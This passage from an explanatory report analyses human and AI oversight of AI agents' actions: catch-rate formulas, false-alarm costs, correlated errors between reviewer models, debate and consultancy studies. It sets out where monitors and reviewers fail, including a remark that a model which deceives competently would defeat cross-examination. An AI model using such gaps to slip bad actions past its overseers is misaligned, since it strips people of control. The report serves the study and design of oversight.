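An adviser can't block actions, so it needs a different formula. Write *a* for the share of bad actions that the adviser flags, *r*₁ for the share of flagged bad actions that the overseer rejects, and *r*₀ for the share of unflagged bad actions that the overseer rejects anyway. Then:

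catch rate = *a*·*r*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*r*₀

Suppose the adviser flags 89% of bad actions, as Anthropic's classifier did in the tester experiment. If the overseer rejects half of the flagged bad actions and a tenth of the unflagged ones (both invented figures), the overseer catches about 46% of bad actions. A perfect adviser would raise that only to 50%, but an overseer who rejected 80% of the flagged bad actions would raise it to about 72% with the original adviser.

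In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) worked out the same relationship for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In their example, which uses invented but realistic numbers, readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the software marks them and 18% when it doesn't. If the software missed a tenth as many of these cancers, the overall miss rate would fall only from 14.3% to 14.0%. On difficult cancers, readers miss 40% with a mark and 90% without one, so the same improvement would cut the miss rate from 60.5% to 42.1%. The best adviser for an overseer may therefore be one that is good at the cases the overseer finds hard, even if it is mediocre at others.

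An adviser can also make oversight worse if the overseer takes its silence as approval. Students in Skitka's study, for example, missed events that their automated aid had not announced. Suppose an overseer working alone catches 30% of bad actions. If an adviser flags half of the bad actions, and the overseer rejects half of the flagged ones but only 5% of the others, the catch rate falls to 27.5%.

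*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checks in the US food-aid programme and found that it helps to review unflagged cases too. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target error rate by reviewing only the flagged cases, while 25 met it by combining the flags with ordinary review. Even when the AI flagged those errors perfectly, adding ordinary review raised the number of jurisdictions meeting the target from 21 to 27, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error.

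### What false alarms cost

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are bad, and a reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly objects to 1% of the others. That makes 9 real catches and about 100 false alarms, so only 9 of 109 flags are real. In general, with *p* for the share of actions that are bad and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

share of flags that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

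An overseer who finds that eleven of every twelve warnings are wrong has good reason to take the next one less seriously. If that lowers *r*₁ from 50% to 20% in the earlier example, the catch rate drops from 46% to 19%, even though the adviser flags the same bad actions.

If two approvers each wrongly object to 1% of acceptable actions and either can block an action, together they block about 2% of acceptable actions, assuming their false alarms are unrelated. Blocking an action only when both object would almost eliminate these false alarms. But two approvers who each catch 13.6% of bad actions, with unrelated errors, would then stop only 1.8% of them.

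Claude Code's auto mode uses a version of this second rule. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage re-examines only those actions. Anthropic reports that the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of real tool calls by its employees, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Both miss rates were measured on only 52 real cases. Applied to the invented 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would flag 858, about 9 of them dangerous, while the full process would flag 48, about 8 of them dangerous. The second stage would therefore avoid about 800 interruptions but miss one more dangerous action, so whether it is worth using depends on how much harm that action would do.

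### What the tester experiment implies

Anthropic's tester experiment provides real judgements about an agent's commands against which to check the formula for two approvers. Between them, the classifier and the testers stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding a human veto to the classifier raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points, while adding the classifier to the human raised it by 76 points.

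The correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was about 0.09. When one reviewer misses very little, even a correlation that small can remove much of what the other could add. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, but they caught 6. Even 16 would have added only 1.5 points, so the human veto added little mainly because the testers caught few dangerous commands of any kind.

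The testers and the classifier judged the commands separately, so these counts don't show how people would respond to the classifier's advice. By the adviser formula, if overseers still caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, they would have to reject more than 99% of the dangerous commands it flagged to stop as many as it would by blocking them itself. Leaving the decision to overseers might let them overrule some false alarms, but the experiment doesn't measure that benefit because Anthropic planted only dangerous commands.

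## Does a neutral second opinion make people follow AI advice less blindly?

The most direct test of a neutral adviser involves AI advice about film reviews, not the actions of AI agents. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three randomised experiments with measures and analyses registered in advance. Online workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. They always saw the answer of an AI model, which was right about 15 of the 20. Some could also see the answer of a *peer*, another online worker. The peers were independent in that they had judged the same reviews earlier without seeing the model's answers, and they gained nothing if anyone agreed with them.

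The researchers had 34 workers judge the film reviews alone to find peers who disagreed with the model to different degrees. They picked the three who agreed with the model most often (77% of the time), three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least (30%). For the first experiment, they divided 428 new participants into four groups. A control group saw only the model's answers, while each of the other groups also saw answers from one set of peers.

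| How often the peers agreed with the AI | Fall in over-reliance (*d*) | Rise in under-reliance (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Here *d* is the difference from the control group's average divided by the standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

People followed the AI less blindly, but their accuracy did not change significantly. With the peers who agreed most, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. The model was wrong on five film reviews and right on 15, so the average participant caught 0.6 more of its errors but rejected 0.9 more of its correct answers.

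The second experiment, with 516 new participants, tested whether the stated source of the second opinions mattered. Lu and colleagues showed the same peers' answers but told half of the participants who saw them that the answers came from a second AI model. The label made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and over-reliance fell in three. In two of the four, accuracy was significantly lower than in the control group. Because people had written all the "AI" opinions, the experiment shows how participants respond to the label. A real second model might make different mistakes. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports a similar result for doctors reading chest X-rays, who were susceptible to wrong advice whether it was attributed to an AI or a radiologist.

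### General doubt or better judgement?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Someone who simply trusts the AI less will catch more of its errors even without that ability.

The peers' accuracy is one reason to suspect that this happened. A peer who agrees with this model on only 30% of the film reviews can be right on at most 55% of them, and only if all six agreements fall on answers the model got right and the peer corrects all five of the model's errors. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that these peers were right about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The middle set was right about 52% of the time and the set that agreed most about 72%, so even the best set was slightly less accurate than the model.

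The peers who agreed least objected to 73% of the model's wrong answers, but also to 69% of its right ones. Their objections barely indicated whether the model was wrong, yet they reduced over-reliance the most. The peers who agreed most were more informative, objecting to 40% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. Even when one of them objected, the model was right 57% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also modelled how people responded to individual opinions. The table converts their results into rejection rates for an average participant and an average film review, using the peers who agreed most.

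| What the participant saw | Rejected a wrong AI answer | Rejected a right AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 21% | 13% |
| Peer agreed with the AI | 29% | 17% |
| Peer disagreed with the AI | 45% | 33% |

Participants were more likely to reject the AI's answer when a second opinion objected to it than when they saw no second opinion, by 24 percentage points for wrong answers and 20 for right ones. They apparently could not tell sound objections from mistaken ones much better than they could judge the AI itself, and they ignored more than half of the sound ones.

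Some results suggest better judgement. When a peer agreed with a wrong AI answer, participants still rejected it more often than the control group did, while the corresponding increase for right answers could have been due to chance. Objections from the peers who agreed least also had more effect when the AI was wrong. Perhaps seeing frequent disagreement made some people read more carefully. But participants spent only about five to eight seconds on each task on average, and every film review was at least 280 words long, so most of them can't have read the whole text. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the amount of disagreement to roughly gauge the AI's accuracy instead of working out who was right in each case.

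In that respect the experiment resembles rubber-stamping quite closely. It suggests that a second opinion can lead a hurried person to reject more AI advice without examining it more.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the usual measures of over-reliance don't separate people who follow an AI from people who would have reached the same answer anyway. The film experiments have this problem because participants never recorded their own answers first. The 34 workers who judged alone were right only 64% of the time, so some of the apparent over-reliance was probably misreading.

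The significance tests for reliance also treat the first experiment's 8,560 decisions as separate observations, although they came from only 428 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The model behind the table allows for differences between people and between film reviews and still shows a clear effect of objections, so the fall in reliance is probably real. But all three experiments used the same five AI errors, and a different five might have been much easier or harder to catch.

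### What the extra catches cost

On accuracy alone, participants would have done well to follow the AI blindly, since that would have made them right 75% of the time. But accuracy counts a wrong approval and a wrong rejection as equally bad. For an agent's actions, what matters more is how many extra false alarms an overseer accepts for each extra catch. Write *o* for the fall in over-reliance and *u* for the rise in under-reliance, with *p* again standing for the share of AI outputs that are bad. Then:

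extra false alarms per extra catch = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*u* / *o*)

With the peers who agreed most, *u*/*o* was about 0.51. The model was wrong a quarter of the time, so each extra catch came with about 1.5 extra false alarms. The second opinion was worth having if a wrong approval did more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If only one action in a hundred is bad, the number of extra false alarms per extra catch rises to about 50, and if one in a thousand is bad, to about 510.

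Suppose each unnecessary rejection wastes two minutes of a developer's time. Fifty of them waste an hour and forty minutes, which is a small loss if the extra catch saves a live database but a large one if it prevents a badly named file. An organisation could therefore reasonably want second opinions on irreversible actions even if those opinions lowered overall accuracy.

This calculation assumes that overseers would respond to objections the same way when bad actions are rare as they did when a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong. They probably wouldn't for long, because if one action in a hundred were bad, even an adviser as good as the best set of peers would raise about 44 false alarms for every real one.

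Judging by the values of *d*, the ratio of extra catches to extra false alarms was also roughly the same with all three sets of peers. Worse peers produced more of both. If doubt produces the catches, a plain warning that the AI is wrong a quarter of the time might work as well and cost less. Lu and colleagues had no group that received only a warning, so their experiments can't settle this.

### Opinions on request

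If objections to correct answers limit the benefit, people might do better by asking for a second opinion only when they have doubts. In the third experiment, with 336 participants, two groups could press a button to see a peer's answer. For one group, the answers came from the set of peers who agreed with the AI most, and for the other, from the set who agreed least.

Across everyone who had the button, results were worse than when the opinions were always shown. Under-reliance rose significantly (*d* = 0.12 and 0.16), over-reliance did not fall significantly, and accuracy stayed about the same. Only 34% of one group and 39% of the other ever pressed the button. Those who did asked for opinions slightly more often when the AI was wrong, though the difference could be due to chance. In the group with the better peers, for instance, they asked on 51% of the AI's errors and 47% of its correct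 answers.

Comparing those who asked with matched controls gave a more hopeful result. Lu and colleagues matched each of the 31 people who had asked the better peers to a control participant with similar age, education, programming knowledge and other characteristics. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matched controls, so their catch rates were 53% and 39%. Accuracy was 73% and 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that under-reliance was about 20% in both groups. The 44 people who asked the peers who agreed least also had lower over-reliance than their matched controls, but their under-reliance was higher.

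The researchers randomly assigned who had the button, but participants chose whether to press it. Those who pressed it may have been more conscientious or more suspicious of AI to begin with, and matching on education or a reasoning test doesn't remove that difference. Nobody in the control group had a button, so the researchers could not identify who in that group would have pressed it.

Another result also casts doubt on the matched comparison. In the group with the better peers, under-reliance rose on average, but apparently not among those who asked for a second opinion. If the matching worked, the increase must have come mostly from people who never saw one. Having the button may have made them doubt the AI, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, 31 matched pairs are weak evidence for offering second opinions only on request.

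A more basic problem with relying on people to ask for a second opinion is that they may ask only when they have doubts. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting melanoma, highly experienced clinicians described turning to AI for a second opinion when they were still unsure. A developer who approves a delete command by reflex isn't unsure, so the opinion has to appear unasked, at least for actions that could do serious damage.

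### How people combine human advice

Research on advice from humans rather than AI gives more reason to expect extra opinions to improve accuracy. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students to estimate the dates of historical events. The students then saw two, four or eight other students' estimates and could revise their own. Seeing two estimates cut the average error by about 27%, from 70 years to 52, and seeing eight cut it by 33%.

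The students would have done even better by taking the median of all the estimates, including their own. Those with two advisers kept their first answer in 38% of cases, although first answers were exactly right less than 5% of the time. They also gave little weight to opinions far from their own. In a follow-up with 75 people, participants gave their own first estimate an average weight of 0.71, compared with the 0.33 it would have had if they had weighted it equally with two advisers' estimates.

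Part of the gain in accuracy depends on the type of question. If one person guesses a date 40 years too early and another 40 years too late, averaging their guesses cancels the errors, but approving a command and rejecting it can't be averaged. The advisers in the date experiment were also fellow students, roughly as good as the people they advised, whereas the peers in Lu and colleagues' study gave their opinions alongside a more accurate AI.

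People tend to dismiss opinions that are far from their own, which is a problem for oversight. A developer who has already decided that a command is fine may discount an objection because it contradicts that decision. Yaniv et al. (2012) found that people who combined others' opinions without first forming their own were more accurate, though less confident. This conflicts with the usual advice to decide for yourself before looking at a machine's answer. Forming a view first protects against copying the machine, but may make people slower to accept a correction. To avoid this, the adviser could judge first, without seeing the agent's proposal, and the overseer could compare that judgment with the proposal before settling on a view.

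Another option is to stop asking the overseer to weigh the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining separate human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice. Its data include 21 endoscopists' diagnoses of 504 lesions. For an agent's actions, the equivalent would be a second approver and a fixed rule, such as blocking the action if either reviewer objects.

### When agreement misleads

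A second opinion that agrees with the first can also do harm if the two are not independent. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had people estimate the calories in foods and then revise their estimates after seeing advice. According to *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a blog post that quotes the paper's method, each person saw three advisers' estimates. On half the trials the researchers drew these at random from a pool of 100, and on the other half they chose the ones closest to the person's first estimate.

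Yaniv and colleagues found that people's judgements were more accurate with the randomly drawn advice, but that people were more confident with the advice chosen to agree with them. Participants bet on their accuracy 58% of the time with the agreeing advisers and 42% with the random ones, even though a caption on the screen told them how the researchers had picked the estimates, so they knew that the agreement meant little.

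Something similar happens with AI advisers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI systems. When an AI offered a correct answer that they could have adopted, teams normally failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. The rate was 64.5% when another AI had confirmed the team's own wrong answer.

Two later lines of work suggest that people can partly recognize false agreement. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* reports experiments in which people found real consensus more convincing than repeated claims from one source, provided the connection between the sources was clear, though they still didn't fully discount the repetition. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, people gave independent sources more weight once they had seen many claims, but treated dependent and independent sources much alike when they had seen only a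 few, which is the position of an overseer with an agent's proposal and one second opinion.

Lu and colleagues did not find this kind of false reassurance. When a peer agreed with the AI, participants were no more likely to follow the AI than the control group was. But those peers had judged separately and disagreed fairly often. A colleague who reads only the agent's summary of a command will probably agree with it, which may reassure the developer without reducing the risk. It would help if the second reviewer also stated what they had checked, for example "read the summary" or "looked up who last changed each branch".

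### From film reviews to agents' actions

Lu and colleagues caution against applying their results to experts or to high-stakes decisions. Expertise reduces the effect of bad AI advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment included no second opinion, so it shows only that experts have room to benefit from one.

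A study of breast screening comes closer to testing a second reviewer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers whose first reader was an AI with those whose first reader was a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Experts can evidently be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. But final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because it wrongly flagged more healthy cases at the chosen threshold.

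A second opinion could be more or less useful for approving an agent's command than for judging a film review. Participants could see everything they needed to judge a review on the screen, and rejecting the AI's answer took no more work than accepting it, so they had less reason than a developer to dismiss an objection. But the peers gave only a one-word verdict, while a second reviewer of a command could give a reason that the developer can check when deciding whom to believe. Lu and colleagues suggest adding a peer's reasons for this purpose but did not test it.

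Their participants also didn't know the peers. A developer might take an objection from a trusted colleague more seriously than one from a stranger, but might also stop reading a command once that colleague said it looked fine.

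## Can another AI system supply the second opinion?

An AI reviewer could check every action an agent proposes, which would cost far too much with human reviewers, and it wouldn't get tired. In Anthropic's tester experiment, the classifier's catch rate stayed flat as sessions went on, while the testers' fell. People also seem willing to listen to an AI reviewer. In the film experiments, believing that a second opinion came from an AI rather than a peer made no significant difference.

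A second model may be wrong on the same cases as the agent, which is the main doubt about using one. If it overlooks the same things, its approval reassures people without making the action safer. Researchers have measured this overlap mostly on exam-style questions, and the experiments on how people respond to several AI systems involve AI advice. None of this evidence comes from people approving an agent's actions.

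### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 60% of the time on Stanford's HELM. If models picked among the wrong answers at random, the rates would be 13% and 33%.

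The overlap can be larger in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that fail a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In older results from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of those, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did.

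These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Whether an overseer can detect a shared failure depends on what the second model has to produce. If it only outputs "approve" or "reject", two models that are both wrong always agree, and nothing reveals the error. If it independently lists which branches to delete, and its list is wrong in a different way from the agent's, the developer can at least see from the mismatch that something is wrong. At HELM's 60%, 40% of shared failures would produce a mismatch, but at 87% only 13% would.

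Even when some model has the right answer, the overseer still has to recognise it. On the Colombian questions, the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. So for about five-sixths of the best model's errors, another model had the correct answer. But a majority vote among 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone. Letting any one of the 15 models block an action would catch more errors, but would probably also cause many false alarms.

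### A reviewer from the same developer

Choosing a reviewer from a different company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, on Hugging Face's leaderboard, when two models both failed, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they shared a developer. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The paper estimates that the rate there would be about 13.5 points higher for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average models.

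Some models from different companies make almost identical errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer therefore can't assume that two models are independent because different companies developed them. A better test would be to run both models on a set of known bad actions and count how many both miss.

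The same paper used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, marking other models' answers correct whenever they matched the judge's own. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers they shared with the judge counted as right. In several cases the overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

The paper connects this pattern to earlier reports of models favouring their own outputs, but favouritism isn't needed to explain it, since the judge's answers were used only as an answer key. Either way, a reviewer from the agent's own developer is likely to pass some bad actions because it would have proposed them too, and hiding the agent's identity or arguments from the reviewer wouldn't prevent this.

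Errors that a developer's models share can also make its reviewer's catch rate look higher than it is. If the developer uses one of its own models to decide which of the agent's actions were actually bad, those errors will never appear in the results. The paper recommends checking each pair of models against known correct answers.

A small model is cheap enough to check everything, but judges in this test also scored models better than themselves too low, because they didn't recognize right answers to questions they had got wrong. A weak reviewer of a strong agent would tend to raise false alarms for the same reason. A stronger reviewer would raise fewer false alarms but would probably share more of the agent's errors.

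### When several AI systems give advice

In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people gave an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials when everyone around them had given it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether a panel of AI advisers creates similar pressure to conform. In the main experiment, 260 online workers in Japan each made 50 predictions of one of three types: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each worker made an initial prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI systems, and then gave a final answer.

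The advisers were simple decision trees, each right on 35 of the 50 cases, with explanations worded by GPT-4o. The participants' initial predictions were right 64% of the time. In two of the three tasks, their final answers were better with three advisers than with one. Accuracy on the income task was about 74% with three advisers and 71% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% and 64%. On the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

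If the trees' errors had been unrelated, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The participants gained much less from the panels than that, partly because they didn't always follow the majority. The trees had also all trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped.

The next table shows what people with three advisers did when their own first answer differed from the majority's.

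| Task | Kept a right answer: all three AIs agreed | Kept a right answer: one AI dissented | Switched to the right answer: all three AIs agreed | Switched to the right answer: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When all three advisers were wrong, most people who had started with the right answer gave it up. One participant wrote of a majority of the advisers, "I felt I had to go along." A single dissenter made people much more likely to keep a right answer but much less likely to correct a wrong one. Across all cases where participants initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was slightly lower with a dissenter than without one (for income, 51% against 57%). As in the film experiments, people seem to have followed the advice less without becoming much better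 at telling when it was wrong.

In the groups with five advisers, one dissenter again partly reduced the pressure to conform. On reoffending, people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when all five advisers agreed and 38% of the time when one dissented. On dating, the figures were 65% and 42%. On income, the fall was smaller and could have been chance. With a three-to-two split, people became less confident, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

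Some of the apparent conformity was reasonable, because unanimous advice was right more often than divided advice. The researchers also didn't control when the trees disagreed, so the cases with a dissenter differed from the unanimous ones and were probably harder. To isolate the effect of dissent, they would have had to add or remove a dissenter at random on the same case. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that their participants partly used the majority as evidence and partly yielded to it.

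Giving the three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy in a follow-up with 88 more people. For someone overseeing an agent, the number of systems that agree seems more likely to matter than how human they appear. Three green ticks from similar models could make a bad action harder to reject than no ticks at all.

### An AI instructed to disagree

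If agreement is the danger, an organisation could instruct a model to object every time. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), with 350 online workers in 120 groups of two or three. Each group discussed eight defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend, with a recommendation from an AI system called RiskComp. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of RiskComp's training data. RiskComp was right about 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others.

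Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, GPT-3.5 argued against either RiskComp's recommendation or the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion whenever someone argued for the position it opposed.

Only one of the four designs significantly improved the groups' accuracy. Groups with an interactive devil's advocate that argued against RiskComp scored 0.135 standard deviations higher than groups without a devil's advocate (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). That is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half a case out of eight. The improvement could easily be chance, because the study tested four designs and the interval barely excludes zero.

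Chiang and colleagues found no clear effect on how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, which a remedy for rubber-stamping should reduce. When it was right, groups that had read three criticisms of it followed it slightly more often than groups that had read none, although this could also be chance. Perhaps the criticisms were weak enough to make the recommendation look better. The interactive version improved accuracy mainly for the kinds of defendants RiskComp had trained on, not for those on whom it did worst.

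An adviser that objects to everything gives no information about which actions are bad, because it flags all the good ones too. Any benefit has to come from prompting people to think. That may happen when a group discusses eight cases, but a developer who sees an automatic objection to every one of 50 commands would probably learn to ignore it.

People may also not welcome an AI that argues against them. Groups with RiskComp's interactive opponent were the most accurate but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) put an AI devil's advocate into groups with unequal power. One junior member said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing, while another thought it was better to save the energy if the decision would be the same anyway. An AI that voices the unpopular view might therefore help a junior reviewer who already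 has doubts more than one who has none.

### Checking a model with its own help

A developer who doubts an agent's command can ask the same model to explain or defend it. Researchers on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for letting a person or a weaker AI system supervise a stronger one, have tested this kind of arrangement. In an encouraging early study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who answered hard questions while chatting with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

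Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those conversations and found a different pattern. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The gap was wider in a replication with a stronger model, at 3.6 messages against 5.8. The pattern did not appear on a reading comprehension task.

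Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that cross-examination did harm. But it fits a simpler explanation for the good results, which is that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Write *k* for the share of questions the person knows and *a* for the model's accuracy on those questions. Then:

gain over the model alone = *k*(1 − *a*)

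Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and defers to the model on the rest. The model gets 75% of the known questions right and 60% of the others, so it scores 66% alone and the pair scores 76%. A better model that gets 99% of the known questions right and 90% of the others scores 93.6% alone, and the pair scores 94%. The person now catches 6% of the model's errors, down from 29%, because nearly all the remaining errors are on questions where the person defers. If the questions also get harder, *k* shrinks. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the later conference version, Recchia and colleagues conclude that this strategy gives no meaningful oversight as models become more capable.

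They then ran an experiment in which existing knowledge would be of little use. They recruited 192 online workers, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The workers answered alone, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Before the chat, half the workers also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

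The workers were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after the chat, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Accuracy was 73% for those who had read both arguments and 69% for those who hadn't, but the arguments had no significant overall benefit. They helped when the model was wrong, and they made people less inclined to move towards its answer. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Telling workers about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect.

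The workers reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In 40, the person drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies, so workers caught only about 21% of the wrong answers through successful questioning. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is wrong but consistent, or that deceives competently.

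Their larger experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. The list made results slightly worse for an early wave of participants and made no difference for later ones, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would be useful for a layperson to research.

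After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, a developer who checks two of six branches and finds both stale might become surer that all six are. Giving overseers more time to check therefore doesn't necessarily make them more likely to reject an action.

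Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. But its average suggests that a second reviewer would lose little accuracy by judging before seeing the agent's proposal.

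Both experiments used long-outdated models, and in both the help came from the model under review or a close copy of it, which is the least independent second opinion available. According to the 2026 version, the results apply to these simple methods and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### Debate between two AI advisers

Debate is a more elaborate use of a second AI adviser. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. This depends on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer.

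In early experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, human judges did better after a debate than after hearing one consultant. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

However, the researchers in those experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted the consultant would be right only half the time. This favoured debate in the comparison. A real adviser usually argues for the answer its own analysis favours. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses its side, so a judge who always defers is as accurate as the adviser, which is much harder for debate to beat. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that, with weak language models as judges, debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy.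 Judges did better with debate when the model under review was wrong, and worse when it was right.

The GPT-3.5 experiment is a rough human version of that comparison, since half the workers read one argument for each side. Again, their answers were better when the model was wrong but no better overall, though they were not clearly worse when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which any scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

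Even if debates bring no overall gain, they could be worth using for irreversible actions if they help people reject bad ones. An organisation would have to limit debates to such actions anyway, because reviewers won't read two arguments about each of 50 routine commands.

Debate guarantees that one model objects, which prevents the false reassurance of two models agreeing but doesn't correct the errors they share. If neither copy of the model has looked up who last changed a branch, the developer will have to choose between two well-written arguments that both leave that fact out.

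## Do two human reviewers catch more than one?

A second person doesn't share the agent's training, so they may notice things that a second model would overlook. But two people who check together share responsibility, which can lead each to check less. Most experiments on this use simulated aircraft or factory automation, a few studies concern AI advice, and none involves people approving an AI agent's actions.

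### Two-person crews

Skitka's follow-up to her flight experiment had 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot was equally responsible for watching the display but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted.

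On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Crews and solo performers did not differ significantly on either measure.

Skitka's report gives no separate averages for crews, but the spread of the scores shows roughly how large an improvement the experiment could have detected. If two people each missed 31% of the events and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. The experiment would very likely have detected an improvement that large, but it could easily have failed to detect a gain of half an event, so it doesn't show that co-pilots were useless.

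The co-pilots were also poorly placed to prevent errors. The arithmetic took up some of their attention. In the terms used for AI agents, they were advisers rather than second approvers, so a co-pilot who noticed a wrong instruction still had to stop the pilot from pressing the button.

Skitka also varied what the students learnt beforehand. Those who heard about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could verify the aid's instructions and 3.31 for those told that they must. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no significant difference. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events. *Automation bias and errors*, the paper Skitka and colleagues published on the experiment in 2000, also reports this result.

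A trained person can at least check a wrong instruction, but they have no cue to look for an unannounced event. Similarly, training might help developers with the permission prompts they see, but not with harmful actions that never produce a prompt.

A parallel experiment at NASA Ames found automation bias in crews of pilots too. But it didn't test pilots working alone, so it can't show whether a second pilot helped.

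### Sharing one check

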